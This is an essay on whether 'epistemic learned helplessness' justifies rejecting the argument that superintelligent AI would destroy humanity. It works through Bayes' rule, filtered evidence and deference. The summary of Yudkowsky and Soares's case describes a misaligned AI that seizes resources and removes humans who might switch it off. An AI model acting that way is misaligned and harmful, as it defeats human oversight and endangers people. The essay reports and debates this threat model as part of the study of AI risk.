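# Epistemic learned helplessness and the argument that AI will destroy humanity

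## What the stance is and how it applies to AI

Epistemic learned helplessness is refusing to let a convincing argument change one's mind because one cannot tell true arguments from false ones on the subject. The psychiatrist and essayist Scott Alexander named and defended the stance in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), mostly with examples from fringe history and medicine. The essay is not about artificial intelligence, but the stance suits some people who follow the AI debate. They work through the argument that AI much more capable than humans would destroy or permanently disempower humanity. Each step seems right and they can find no mistake, but they still do not believe the conclusion.

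Under this stance, someone can grant every step of an argument and still reject its conclusion without refuting it. Clever arguments for extreme conclusions usually fail, so finding one convincing is weak evidence that its conclusion is true. Without that reason, the rejection would seem irrational, since "I just don't buy it" is hardly an explanation.

### The AI extinction argument

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) presents the argument to a general audience. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and Nate Soares is its president. Their case can be summarized in five steps.

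1. Unless governments stop them, companies will sooner or later build superintelligence, which Soares defined in an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk as AI better than the best human at every mental task. The grounds, as Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, summarises them, are that some executives openly plan to build it, that AI can speed up AI research, and that no law of physics holds machines below the level of brains.
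2. Engineers grow such systems and do not design them. A training algorithm nudges billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good. Nobody can read from the weights how the system will behave in a new situation, much as parents can make a baby without knowing how its DNA will shape its conduct.
3. Training a system to succeed makes it pursue goals. This implies no feelings. The chess program Stockfish defends its queen, lays traps and changes plan when blocked, and in that sense it "wants" to win. MIRI's *The Problem*, the institute's own statement of the case, defines goal-oriented behaviour as persistently changing the world so as to bring about a specific long-term outcome, and treats it as nearly inseparable from skill at long, difficult projects.
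4. The goals will not be the ones the engineers intended. Natural selection favoured ancestors who found energy-rich food, and it did so by giving them a taste for sugar. Their descendants invented sucralose, which satisfies the taste and contains no energy. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) draws out the parallel: training can reward only outward behaviour, such as answers that people approve of, and the inner preferences it leaves behind may come apart from human welfare once the AI has more control over its surroundings than it had in training.
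5. A superintelligence with such goals would destroy humanity, and would not need to hate anyone to do it. People clear the forests where orangutans live because they want the land. More resources help with almost any goal, and a human who might switch the machine off is an obstacle to almost any goal. In the resulting conflict, Yudkowsky and Soares write, humanity would fare like a cavalry regiment of 1825 against a modern army.

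The book's conclusion is conditional, as its title indicates, and the authors want an international treaty to prevent the condition from being met. They are confident that the conditional is true. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not respond aggressively and soon.

A reader may also accept premises beyond these five steps without noticing. The Argument's review *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* lists two that the book relies on with little defence: that nobody can soon build a superintelligence that answers questions well and has no long-term goals of its own, and that it makes no sense to wait for further warning signs. People who say they find the argument convincing have usually followed a well-written book and noticed nothing wrong, without checking each premise.

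Many people resist the conclusion in the ordinary way, by saying which step they doubt. In a blog post named after the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson doubts that an AI's goals are independent of its abilities in the sense that will matter in practice. He also suspects that practical bottlenecks would slow an AI that tried to cover the earth with self-replicating machines. Despite these doubts, the book shifted his view somewhat, and he wants governments to take a more cautious approach.

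Other reactions are closer to the puzzle. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, wrote an endorsement for Yudkowsky and Soares in which he remains sceptical that the present course leads to extinction but allows that this may be "a failure of imagination on my part". In *Rethinking AI*, the writer Sarah Constantin withdrew an April 2023 essay explaining why she was not an "AI doomer". That essay had rested mainly on doubts that current methods would ever produce real minds. She no longer has those doubts, but she adds that emotionally she is still not worried. Alexander's essay contains one answer to whether anything else can justify a feeling that outlasts the reasons once given for it.

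### Alexander's essay

A friend in business had complained to Alexander that the people he was trying to hire lacked the basic skill of believing arguments. By this he meant accepting the conclusion of a valid argument, even if it is unpopular or inconvenient. The friend thought that much of the point of the Center for Applied Rationality, an organisation that teaches reasoning skills, was to find or create people who would believe something once it had been proved to them. Alexander nodded along, but a few hours later he decided that this would be the worst idea ever.

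Alexander's reasoning starts from differences in skill at arguing. He thinks he could out-argue a person with little education on almost any topic, until that person could only protest that everything fits together but is still wrong. The protest would often be correct. People who have spent their lives refining the case for one position could do the same to him.

He had met such people in print when he was young and read pseudohistory. His example of the genre at its best is Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, which rewrites the chronology of the ancient Near East. It seemed so obviously correct that he could barely bring himself to look for rebuttals. When he did read them, they seemed so devastating that he could not believe he had fallen for Velikovsky. Then he read the replies to the rebuttals and felt silly for having doubted. This went on for several more rounds.

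Reading other cranks freed him, not any greater clarity in the consensus view. Several were nearly as gifted as Velikovsky, and each had seemingly insurmountable evidence, but their theories contradicted one another. Noah's Flood could not be a folk memory of the fall of Atlantis and also of a shift in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation, or giant waves from a meteor strike.

The rival theories are the best evidence in the essay, better than the cycle of rebuttals, which might only mean that Alexander had not read enough yet. If four incompatible theories all seem practically proven to him, at least three of those impressions are mistaken, and he can tell this without knowing any ancient history. He concluded that he was gullible in that field. Since he didn't want to spend thirty years learning it, he chose to accept what professors of archaeology believe. If someone gives him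 a good argument that the Early Bronze Age was quite different from the textbook account, he will agree that it makes complete sense and refuse to change his mind. He calls this the correct Bayesian action, because if false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, sounding convincing is no evidence that an argument is true.

Alexander trusts his own reason in most matters and takes this stance only towards notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He thinks most other people should apply it much more widely. Politicians, crooked businessmen and smooth-talking lovers could argue an unguarded person into anything, so people sensibly refuse to let anyone talk them into beliefs that sound "weird". He admits that this defence works against whatever sounds weird locally, which in some circles includes the claim that astrology doesn't work.

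Alexander then argues against a virtue his friends prized, which they called taking ideas seriously: acting on the conclusions one's reasoning reaches. He says this is a bad strategy for 99% of people, 99% of the time, or at least the last skill they should learn. His friends had noticed that the people who took ideas most seriously were also the cleverest, and supposed that it takes cleverness to overcome a natural reluctance. Alexander suggests instead that only very clever people can take ideas seriously without quick disaster, so everyone else gets hurt and stops. Even clever people make exceptions. He had never heard a coherent refutation of the simulation argument, which holds that we may well be living in a computer simulation, but he had never met anyone who fully lived by it.

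Engineers and doctors illustrate the extremes. Alexander recalls a study that found militant Islamist terrorists to be disproportionately well-off and college-educated, many of them engineers. He conjectures that a bright engineer has never lost badly to an argument above his level, so when somebody presents a good case for terrorism, he concludes that he ought to become a terrorist. A person with more experience of losing arguments would reply that you can prove anything with arguments, and would not act on the case. Alexander also once heard someone complain both that doctors ignore exciting new studies and that 50% to 90% of medical studies are wrong. Doctors ignore new studies because so many are wrong. Good doctors wait until a finding has survived repeated studies and meta-analyses, and they rely on institutes that sift the results.

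The engineers are weak evidence because Alexander does not name the study and himself mentions a competing explanation, that engineering trains people to see the world in black and white. The doctors are a better example, though of something slightly different. A doctor who ignores a surprising new paper has a procedure for finding out later whether it was right, and will change practice if it was. Alexander's reader of pseudohistory can turn to archaeologists. Both the doctor and the reader have a substitute for judging the arguments themselves, and the essay does not describe what someone without one should do.

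Alexander concedes at the end of the essay that he is glad some people never develop epistemic learned helplessness, or develop it only in certain domains. He writes that these people are more likely to become terrorists, Velikovskians or homeopaths, but that only they can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong and spread the news until normal people start to consider it. He is also glad that the stance exists, calling it "a pretty useful social safety valve most of the time". By his account, the stance is good for most people who hold it, but a society where everyone held it could not correct its deepest mistakes.

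### The two versions, and the name

Alexander published the essay on his LiveJournal in January 2013. He reposted a slightly edited version, Slate Star Codex's *[REPOST] Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, on his later blog in 2019. Most of the edits soften the tone. He changed the "average high school dropout" to the "average uneducated person" and "the worst idea ever" to "a terrible idea", and he replaced mentions of the hiring pool and the Center for Applied Rationality with a friend who envisioned an art of rationality. He also removed a note at the top in which he had guessed that he was only approaching the familiar idea of compartmentalisation (keeping some beliefs from affecting others) from a new angle.

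The 2019 Slate Star Codex version leaves out part of Alexander's 2013 reasoning, in which he described his unease about *Good Calories, Bad Calories*, a book that attacks mainstream nutrition advice. The book made a strong case that the medical establishment can be very wrong, and he had no good standard for deciding whether to dismiss it as another Velikovsky or conclude that the establishment was untrustworthy. If the establishment was untrustworthy, he did not know how much of it to reject, or whether he now had to read the papers in favour of homeopathy with an open mind. The 2019 version goes straight from the institutes that filter medical research to the closing concession. The cut makes the text tidier but removes the hardest case for the stance, an argument against the authority one would otherwise fall back on.

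The term "learned helplessness" comes from experimental psychology. Farnam Street's *The ability to choose cannot be taken away or even given away* describes a 1960s experiment in which Martin Seligman and Steven Maier sorted dogs into three groups. One group received electric shocks that they could stop by pressing a lever, a second received the same shocks but could not stop them, and a third received none. The researchers then put the dogs in a box where they could all escape a shock by jumping a low barrier. Most of the dogs that had been unable to stop the earlier shocks lay down and endured the new ones. In *Learned helplessness in humans* (1978), Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale criticised and revised the theory as it applied to people.

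Alexander's term is an odd choice for a response that he thinks is often correct, because it originally described a mistake. The dogs learned that they couldn't escape the shocks in the harness, and then didn't try to escape in the box, where they could have. Likewise, a person may learn from pseudohistory that their judgement is worthless there, and then distrust it in a field where they could have judged well.

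### Valid arguments and sound ones

The friend's complaint confuses validity with soundness. An argument is *valid* if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. It is *sound* if it is valid and its premises are true. "All birds can fly; penguins are birds; so penguins can fly" is valid but unsound. Nobody has a duty to believe a conclusion just because the argument for it is valid. Validity only rules out accepting all the premises while denying the conclusion, so a person who finds the conclusion incredible may give up a premise.

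A sound argument guarantees a true conclusion, but readers can't directly see whether an argument is sound. They can only see that it seems sound. An argument is convincing, in the sense used here, when its steps seem to follow, its premises look right, and a search for errors finds none. Alexander objects to treating convincing arguments as if they were sound, and this objection doesn't dispute any rule of logic.

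The AI extinction argument is also less strict than a proof. MIRI states its central steps as likelihoods, saying that a superintelligence is "very likely" to show goal-oriented behaviour and "very likely" to pursue the wrong goals. Someone who accepts the whole argument believes that extinction is probable, but may still think that any single step could fail.

### The case for setting the argument aside

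Applied to AI, Alexander's reasoning can take the following form.

1. In some fields a reader cannot tell true arguments from false ones by how convincing they are.
2. In such a field, the convincingness of an argument is no evidence for its conclusion.
3. The AI extinction argument belongs to such a field.
4. What remains once the reader sets the argument aside does not support its conclusion.
5. So the reader may keep the view they held before meeting the argument.

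The first premise depends on the reader as well as the field. An archaeologist is better placed than Alexander to judge Velikovsky, and a machine learning specialist may be better placed than a lawyer to judge *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The same book could give one reader good evidence and another none. The step from (1) to (2) also requires the first premise to hold strictly, because if true arguments convince the reader even somewhat more often than false ones, an argument's convincingness is still weak evidence that it is true.

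Alexander never had to consider the third premise. His exemption covers arguments that are notoriously deceptive and belong to fields he knows little about. Most readers know little about AI, but whether the arguments about it are notoriously deceptive is open to dispute. It would help to find a set of equally convincing arguments about advanced AI that cannot all be true, since a similar discovery led Alexander to stop believing Velikovsky.

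The fourth premise was easy to accept for ancient history because the professors agreed with one another and against the cranks. Experts on AI don't agree in this way. MIRI cites a one-sentence public statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, whom MIRI describes as the three most cited living scientists in the field. Hinton has at different times put the danger at 10% within twenty years and at more than 50%. A reader who sets the argument aside and turns to eminent experts, as Alexander did, will find some of them alarmed.

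The conclusion is more modest than Alexander's own policy of refusing to admit "even the slightest possibility" that the other side might be right. If an argument's convincingness is no evidence that it is true, a reader who gave human extinction from AI a one in ten chance before reading the book should still give it one in ten afterwards.

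## How much a convincing argument should change a belief

Alexander claims that ignoring a convincing argument can be the correct Bayesian action. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, implies that he is right only under narrow conditions. However, a reader who only just misses those conditions will make only a small error by ignoring the argument.

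### Bayes' rule in odds form

The arithmetic is easiest with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 1% is the same as odds of 1 to 99, and 50% is the same as 1 to 1. The University of Dundee's *Bayes’ rule*, a section of an online textbook, gives the rule in this form as a single multiplication:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

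The prior odds are the reader's odds that a claim is true before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. In an explainer on the web forum LessWrong, DanielLC, AstraSequi and Ruby define it as the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

The evidence is that a particular reader looked for a flaw in an argument and found none. The likelihood ratio is the chance of this happening if the conclusion is true, divided by the chance if it is false. The ratio is near 1 for a reader who falls for every well-written book, and much higher for one who rarely falls for bad arguments.

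Suppose a reader gives a claim a probability of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, and then meets a convincing argument for it. With a ratio of 1, the probability stays at 1%. With a ratio of 3, the odds rise to 3 to 99, a probability of about 2.9%. With a ratio of 5, the odds rise to 5 to 99, or about 4.8%. The ratio would have to be 99 for the probability to reach 50%.

So a reader can find no mistake in an argument, revise their belief exactly as the rule requires, and still think the conclusion very probably false. "I can't refute it, but I don't believe it" is a consistent position for anyone who starts from a low enough prior, even if convincing arguments are decent evidence for them. The position gets harder to hold as the prior rises:

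| Prior | Ratio 1 | Ratio 1.5 | Ratio 3 | Ratio 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1.5% | 2.9% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 10% | 14% | 25% | 36% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 75% | 83% |

### When ignoring the argument is correct

Alexander's advice to stick with the prior follows only if false arguments convince him just as often as true ones, so that the ratio is exactly 1. His history with Velikovsky supports a ratio close to 1.

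The ratio also has an upper limit, which readers can estimate without any expertise from how often false arguments have fooled them. Alexander could do this for ancient history because the theories that convinced him contradicted one another. True arguments can't convince a reader more than 100% of the time, so the ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the rate at which false arguments convince that reader. If skilful false arguments in some field succeed 80% of the time, the ratio is at most 1.25, and a prior of 1% can rise only to about 1.2%. If they succeed only 10% of the time, the ratio can be as high as 10.

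Even a ratio of 1.25 should raise a belief slightly. In *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, dkl9 (2023) argues that the ratio is usually above 1, even when the arguer chose the conclusion in advance. Making a convincing argument takes work, and for many false claims a clever arguer with ordinary resources cannot do it, so the existence of a convincing argument is some evidence that the claim is true. If convincing arguments for false claims are easy to make, dkl9 adds, then "you're convinced by the wrong things". Alexander would accept that this is true of him in ancient history, so the objection has little force against him there. It has more force against someone who extends the stance to AI without ever having fallen for a false argument on that subject.

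Elsewhere Alexander implies a ratio above 1. In Slate Star Codex's *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, he calls logical debate an "asymmetric weapon" because it works better for people who are right than for people who are wrong, whereas violence, rhetoric and documentaries serve both sides equally well. He requires that the two people debating have chosen to talk, respect each other, keep to the subject and have no audience to impress. Even then, he writes, truth is a weak signal, but people have to believe that their minds detect it at least a little better than chance, which in Bayesian terms is a ratio a little above 1. The essay gives less reason to trust a persuasive book, which is not a debate of this kind and may owe part of its effect to rhetoric.

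The ratio could also fall below 1. Alexander raised this worry in *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* (2019), published on Slate Star Codex three days after he reposted the essay on epistemic learned helplessness there. Reading about reason and cultural evolution had led him to ask whether reasoning sometimes favours the wrong side. If false claims in some field attracted much better writers than true ones, a convincing argument there would count against its conclusion. A ratio of 0.5 would lower a prior of 1% to 0.5%.

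Nobody can measure their own ratio precisely enough to know that it is exactly 1, and experiments give some reason to expect a higher one. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports that an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 12 points using facts and by only about 4 without them. But a reader whose ratio is 1.1 should raise a prior of 1% only to 1.1%, so they lose very little by acting as if the ratio were 1. Alexander's rule is therefore a good approximation for Bronze Age chronology.

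### What selection does to the ratio

Most arguments reach a reader because they impressed a publisher, reviewer or friend, and this selection can make a convincing argument much weaker evidence for its conclusion.

Suppose that ten advocates each try to write a case for a claim in which a given reader will find no flaw. Each advocate succeeds with probability 0.5 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. These numbers are illustrative too. A reader who picks one advocate at random and finds no flaw has evidence with a ratio of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. Now suppose that only the best of the ten cases reaches the reader, who does not see the others. The reader will then meet a flawless-seeming case whenever at least one advocate succeeds:

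- If the claim is true, the probability is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.999.
- If the claim is false, the probability is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.651.

The ratio falls from 5 to about 1.5, and a prior of 1% rises to about 1.5% instead of 4.8%. With thirty advocates the ratio is about 1.04. This reader is a fairly good judge, convinced by a single false case only one time in ten, but after enough filtering they are in almost the same position as Alexander was with Velikovsky. The forecaster Nuño Sempere claims that arguments about AI risk have been filtered in this way.

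When so many people are trying to make a convincing case, their failure to do so is strong evidence against the claim. If all ten advocates had failed, the ratio would have been about 1 to 357 against it. Econlib's *The Bayesian Prisoners Dilemma* recommends asking whether an article's evidence for a claim is stronger or weaker than you would have expected, and moving towards the claim only if it is stronger. A reader who opens a celebrated book by lifelong advocates should expect it to be good, and should change their mind only to the extent that it is better than they expected.

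Yudkowsky described the general problem long before he wrote a book about AI extinction. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a coin that is equally likely to be biased towards heads or tails, and so comes up heads either two thirds or one third of the time. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. Each head, taken alone, is twice as likely if the coin favours heads. But Yudkowsky writes that the probability that the coin favours heads could be almost anything, because it depends on how the speaker chose which flips to report.

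The same true report of three heads supports different probabilities depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report. If the speaker picked those three flips before seeing any results, the ratio is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 and the probability is 89%. If the speaker reports three heads whenever there are at least three to report, the ratio is about 1.4 and the probability is 59%. If the speaker reports every head, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the probability is 6%.

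The economics paper *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) models a "selection-naive" receiver, who carefully weighs every item shown but ignores how advocates chose the items. In the example of the ten advocates, this receiver would use a ratio of 5 instead of the correct 1.5.

To make the correction, however, readers need to know roughly how many attempts there were. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender who shows the result of one public experiment and can then run more in private, disclosing only the results that help. If the receiver knows the maximum number of extra experiments, the sender can prove that nothing is hidden by running that many, even uninformative ones, and disclosing every result. If the receiver is unsure of the maximum, the sender cannot prove this and can lose credibility. Readers of *If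 Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* have a similar problem, because they cannot tell how many other attempts to make its case failed to persuade.

But selection does not always weaken evidence. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) shows that the best results from a larger sample can be more or less informative than the same number of random ones, depending on how the data are distributed. The ten-advocate example loses information because the reader can record only whether they found a flaw, and only one of the ten arguments has to pass that test. A reader who could grade arguments on an open-ended scale might learn more from the best of ten than from one chosen at random. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of ten varies only about 0.6 times as much as a single attempt, so a consistent difference in quality between true and false cases would stand out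 more. This helps only readers who know the number of attempts and can grade that finely, and people in Alexander's position can't.

Yudkowsky also warns against overusing the idea of filtering, as in "That argument was filtered, therefore I can ignore it." People who know a debate well already know the best points on their own side. A contrary argument gives them no reason to suppose that more evidence for their side exists, so they have to face the uncomfortable facts in it. The people who should beware are those hearing one side of an argument for the first time. The ten-advocate example partly supports him, because filtering pushes the ratio towards 1 but never all the way.

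A survey at Harvard in March 2026 gives a rough idea of how much the AI extinction argument moves people who hear it. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, questioned the audience before and after a short talk by Soares and a longer conversation in which Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, raised counterarguments. They asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, which would be a ratio of about 1.3 for a single listener. The median rose from 50% to 70%, a ratio of about 2.3, but respondents chose from seven broad ranges, so the actual change may have been smaller.

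Most of the audience (61%) gave the same answer before and after the talk. The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their answers by 12 points on average, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs and two lowered them. Updating by Bayes' rule could produce this pattern, since experts have already counted the argument in their priors. The pattern could also appear if newcomers are easy to fool. The audience had chosen to attend, and Soares was the speaker and a co-author of the study, so the result is a better guide to how much such a talk persuades people than to how much it should.

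### Where the prior comes from

A ratio of 1 leaves the prior unchanged rather than reducing it to zero. Alexander's refusal to admit "even the slightest possibility" that the other side is right would need a prior of exactly zero. Zero multiplied by any ratio is still zero, so someone with that prior could learn nothing from a new excavation, or from the whole archaeological profession changing its mind. But Alexander accepts what the professors believe, so presumably he would follow them if they changed their minds. His phrase makes sense as a policy for conversations with cranks, but would contradict the rest of his position if read as a probability.

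Bayes' rule also doesn't specify the prior, and much of the disagreement about AI is about what it should be. Logan Zoellner's LessWrong post, *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, is an unusually explicit attempt to do the whole calculation. Zoellner puts the probability of doom at 2–20% and sorts the arguments for it into bad and weak ones. The bad arguments are long lists of poorly supported claims, which he ignores, in effect giving them a likelihood ratio of 1. The weak arguments are roughly that artificial general intelligence will be powerful, that powerful systems can do unpredictable things, and that it could therefore doom everyone. He regards most of these as rephrasings of one another and counts them together as one bit of evidence, a likelihood ratio of 2.

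Zoellner's prior is the 13% that the prediction site Manifold gave for AI wiping out humanity before 2100. He writes that one more bit of evidence raises this to 30%, but the correct figure is about 23%. A probability of 13% is odds of 13 to 87, or about 0.15. One bit doubles the odds to about 0.30, which is a probability of 0.30 / 1.30. Reaching 30% would take a ratio of about 2.9, or roughly one and a half bits. The error works against Zoellner's own case, since the corrected figure is lower.

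Counting the weak arguments as one is sensible if they restate one idea, because bits add up only when arguments are independent. Five independent arguments worth one bit each would have a combined ratio of 32 and would raise a probability of 13% to about 83%.

Zoellner is less convincing about long arguments. He tells a commenter that ten claims, each 75% likely, would amount to nothing because 0.75¹⁰ is about 0.05. The multiplication is right if each claim is 75% likely given the ones before it. But the result is the probability that all ten are true. If together they imply doom, doom is at least that likely, and any other way it could happen raises the probability. About 5% is within Zoellner's own range and well above the prior of a reader who began at 1%.

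Other commenters dispute the 13%. One starts at 50%, arguing that no species has ever created something smarter than itself, so there are no relevant observations. Another points out that a market on human extinction can only pay people who bet against extinction, which may hold the price down. Kestin and Soares cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. One bit of evidence would raise the researchers' median to just under 10% and the commenter's 50% to 67%, so the choice of starting point matters much more than the single bit.

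*Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen as arguing that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof, and that the claim that AI will destroy humanity is extraordinary. In Bayesian terms, he has a very low prior and so demands evidence with a very high likelihood ratio. Someone with a prior of one in a million would need a ratio of about a million to reach even odds. The paper marks the second premise, that the claim is extraordinary, as implicit, and someone who starts at 50% would reject it.

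Someone who updates on the argument may also count it twice. A prior should leave out the evidence about to be added, but many traders and AI researchers had already heard the extinction argument when they gave their figures. Zoellner sees the problem, since he adds his bit on the generous assumption that nobody betting on Manifold had heard the argument. If people who take the stance adopt the experts' figure and then set the argument aside, their number still includes whatever effect the argument had on the experts.

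### When critics look for a flaw

A reader's failure to find a mistake in an argument may be very weak evidence that the argument is sound. If many competent critics have also failed to find one, that is separate evidence, which the reader can use without being able to judge the argument.

If an argument has a flaw and each of *n* critics independently has a probability *d* of finding it, the probability that they all miss it is (1 − *d*)ⁿ. A sound argument has no flaw to find, so the critics' failure to find one favours soundness by a ratio of 1 / (1 − *d*)ⁿ. The ratio is about 1.3 for five critics who skim the book for a review, each with a 5% chance of spotting the flaw, and 32 for five specialists who spend months on it, each with a 50% chance. These figures are again illustrative, and the second depends heavily on independence, because critics with the same training may share a blind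 spot. The ratio also applies to the argument and not directly to its conclusion, which could be true even if the argument is flawed.

Many critics of the argument about AI say they have found a flaw in it. Aaronson's objection concerns the link between an AI's goals and its abilities. According to *Why They Disagree*, Andreessen thinks the argument contradicts itself because it describes an AI that can destroy the world but is so limited that a bug or blind rule-following would derail it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) formalises another objection, that AI threatens humanity's existence only through human frailty. On this view, people should work on those frailties, which is worth doing anyway, and there is little need to spend much on AI takeover scenarios. The paper acknowledges that this last conclusion is debatable. Even if the conclusion is right, the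 objection is mainly about where to spend resources and does not identify which of Yudkowsky and Soares's steps is false.

A reader who can't tell good arguments from bad ones can't tell good rebuttals from bad ones either. Yudkowsky suggests that weak opposition to a theory can be reassuring. He writes that, in a way, nobody can really trust the theory of natural selection until they have listened to creationists for five minutes. One commenter on his essay reasons that a flaky case against something was probably the best its opponents could make. This reasoning helps only readers who can see that the case is flaky, and the young Alexander could not have done so.

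Such a reader can at least check whether the critics agree with one another. If an argument has an obvious mistake, most competent people who look hard should point to the same step, and Aaronson and Andreessen do not. Their disagreement is a weak sign that the AI extinction argument has no obvious mistake, but the argument could easily have a subtle one.

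## How the stance differs from base-rate scepticism, deference and modesty

Someone who says "I can't find the mistake, but I don't believe it" could have any of several reasons. They might think that claims of this kind hardly ever come true. They might distrust their own ability to judge arguments on the subject, which is epistemic learned helplessness. They might defer to experts, or think that nobody should trust their own reasoning much more than other people's. These attitudes are easy to confuse because many people hold more than one, but they rest on different evidence and can lead to very different probabilities.

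### The four attitudes

A *base-rate sceptic* doubts the claim because claims of the same kind have seldom come true, which lowers the prior in Bayes' rule. Base-rate sceptics may still trust their own judgement and count a convincing argument as decent evidence.

People with *epistemic learned helplessness* doubt their own judgement in a particular field, so they give an argument in that field a likelihood ratio of about 1 and keep their prior, whether it is high or low. A base-rate sceptic who starts with a 0.1% probability of extinction from AI and gives the argument for it a likelihood ratio of 5 ends at about 0.5%. A reader with epistemic learned helplessness who starts at 10% stays at 10%. Both can honestly report that the argument failed to persuade them, but the second reader thinks extinction is about twenty times as likely as the sceptic does.

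People who *defer* adopt the view of others whom they judge more reliable. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) compares a layperson's brain to a sundial and an expert's to an atomic clock. Once someone has read the clock, the sundial adds practically no information about the time. A person who defers may still find their own judgement useful when there is no expert to consult, whereas a person with epistemic learned helplessness thinks their own judgement is unreliable and would ignore it even then.

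*Modest epistemology* is the most general of the four. In the strong form that Lewis defends, people should, in virtually all cases, give their own conviction no more weight than that of one "epistemic peer", meaning someone equally well placed to judge. If a reader puts extinction from AI at 50% and nine peers put it at 5%, a simple average gives 9.5%. Because the reader's own judgement still counts, a new book that raises their figure to 80% also raises the average, to 12.5%. Under epistemic learned helplessness, the book would change nothing. Modesty also covers nearly every subject, while Alexander trusts his own reason in most matters.

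| Attitude | What the person doubts | What would change their mind |
|---|---|---|
| Base-rate scepticism | The claim | A different reference class, or evidence strong enough to outweigh the low prior |
| Epistemic learned helplessness | Their own judgement of arguments in one field | Proof that they can judge such arguments |
| Deference | Their own judgement compared with the experts' | A shift in expert opinion |
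| Modest epistemology | Any one person's judgement, including their own | A shift in the opinions of peers and experts, or proof that they judge better than their peers |

A reader with epistemic learned helplessness might take a test on arguments about AI, half of which contain hidden errors, and catch nearly all of the errors. That reader would then have to take the AI extinction argument seriously, even though AI research, expert opinion and the history of failed prophecies had not changed. The same result would not change the mind of a base-rate sceptic who had never doubted their own judgement.

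Alexander combines the stance with deference, since he ignores arguments about the Bronze Age and then accepts what the professors believe. A law student who commented on the Slate Star Codex version of his essay described a case in which the two would have led to different conclusions. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927) the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilisation. The student had researched the history of eugenics and found that virtually everyone involved had very convincing legal and scientific arguments for it. The only dissenter was Pierce Butler, a conservative Catholic who gave no reasons and whom the student considered wrong about everything else. Someone who ignored the arguments but deferred to eminent opinion would still have supported sterilisation, while someone who ignored them and kept an ordinary conviction that the state may not do this to people would have opposed it. The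 student allows that Butler may just have been lucky, and one well-chosen case can't show that deference usually fails.

### Two test cases

Suppose a linguist argues over forty pages that a river takes its name from one extinct language and not another. A lay reader can't tell a wrong step about ancient sound changes from a right one. A base-rate sceptic doesn't object to the conclusion, because plenty of rivers take their names from extinct languages. A reader with epistemic learned helplessness thinks the argument would have seemed equally plausible if it were wrong, and so stays at even odds. People who defer look up what other linguists think. Modest people do much the same, because linguists are better placed to judge, but if no linguist had an opinion, they would give a friend's impression the same weight as their own.

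Suppose a neighbour warns that the hillside above the village will collapse within days and bury it. The neighbour has driven in a stake on each side of a crack, and anyone with a tape measure can check that the gap has widened by 20 centimetres since yesterday. Epistemic learned helplessness gives no reason to doubt the warning, because reading a tape measure takes no skill at judging arguments and the step from a widening crack to a landslide is short. A base-rate sceptic would hesitate, because warnings that a whole village will be destroyed rarely come true. If one such warning in 10,000 is correct, and a crack is 1,000 times as likely to widen like this before a landslide as otherwise, the probability rises from 0.01% to about 9%. The sceptic still thinks the disaster unlikely, but should leave the village. People who defer would telephone a geologist, and modest people would ask what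 their neighbours made of the same measurement.

The AI extinction argument has an even more extreme conclusion than the neighbour's warning, and most readers can't check its steps with anything as simple as a tape measure. Base-rate scepticism and epistemic learned helplessness therefore both give people a reason to resist the conclusion, and someone who resists it may not know which reason they are acting on.

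### The AI messiah

In *The AI Messiah* (2022), the political scientist Ryan Briggs applied base-rate scepticism to AI. He imagined a man who announces that God is coming to earth, maybe in 100 or 200 years but maybe in 20. The man says that everyone will die or suffer hell on earth if people are unprepared, but that if they prepare well they will have heaven on earth, and their descendants may spread across the galaxy. Briggs claimed that most arguments for investing heavily in AI alignment, the effort to give AI the goals its makers intend, have the same form. He gave such arguments very close to zero weight, mostly because people have made many claims like this and all of them so far have been wrong.

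Briggs also rejected deference. He would not change his view much in response to surveys of experts inside the community making the claim, because doing so seemed circular and deferring to such people in the past would have misled him.

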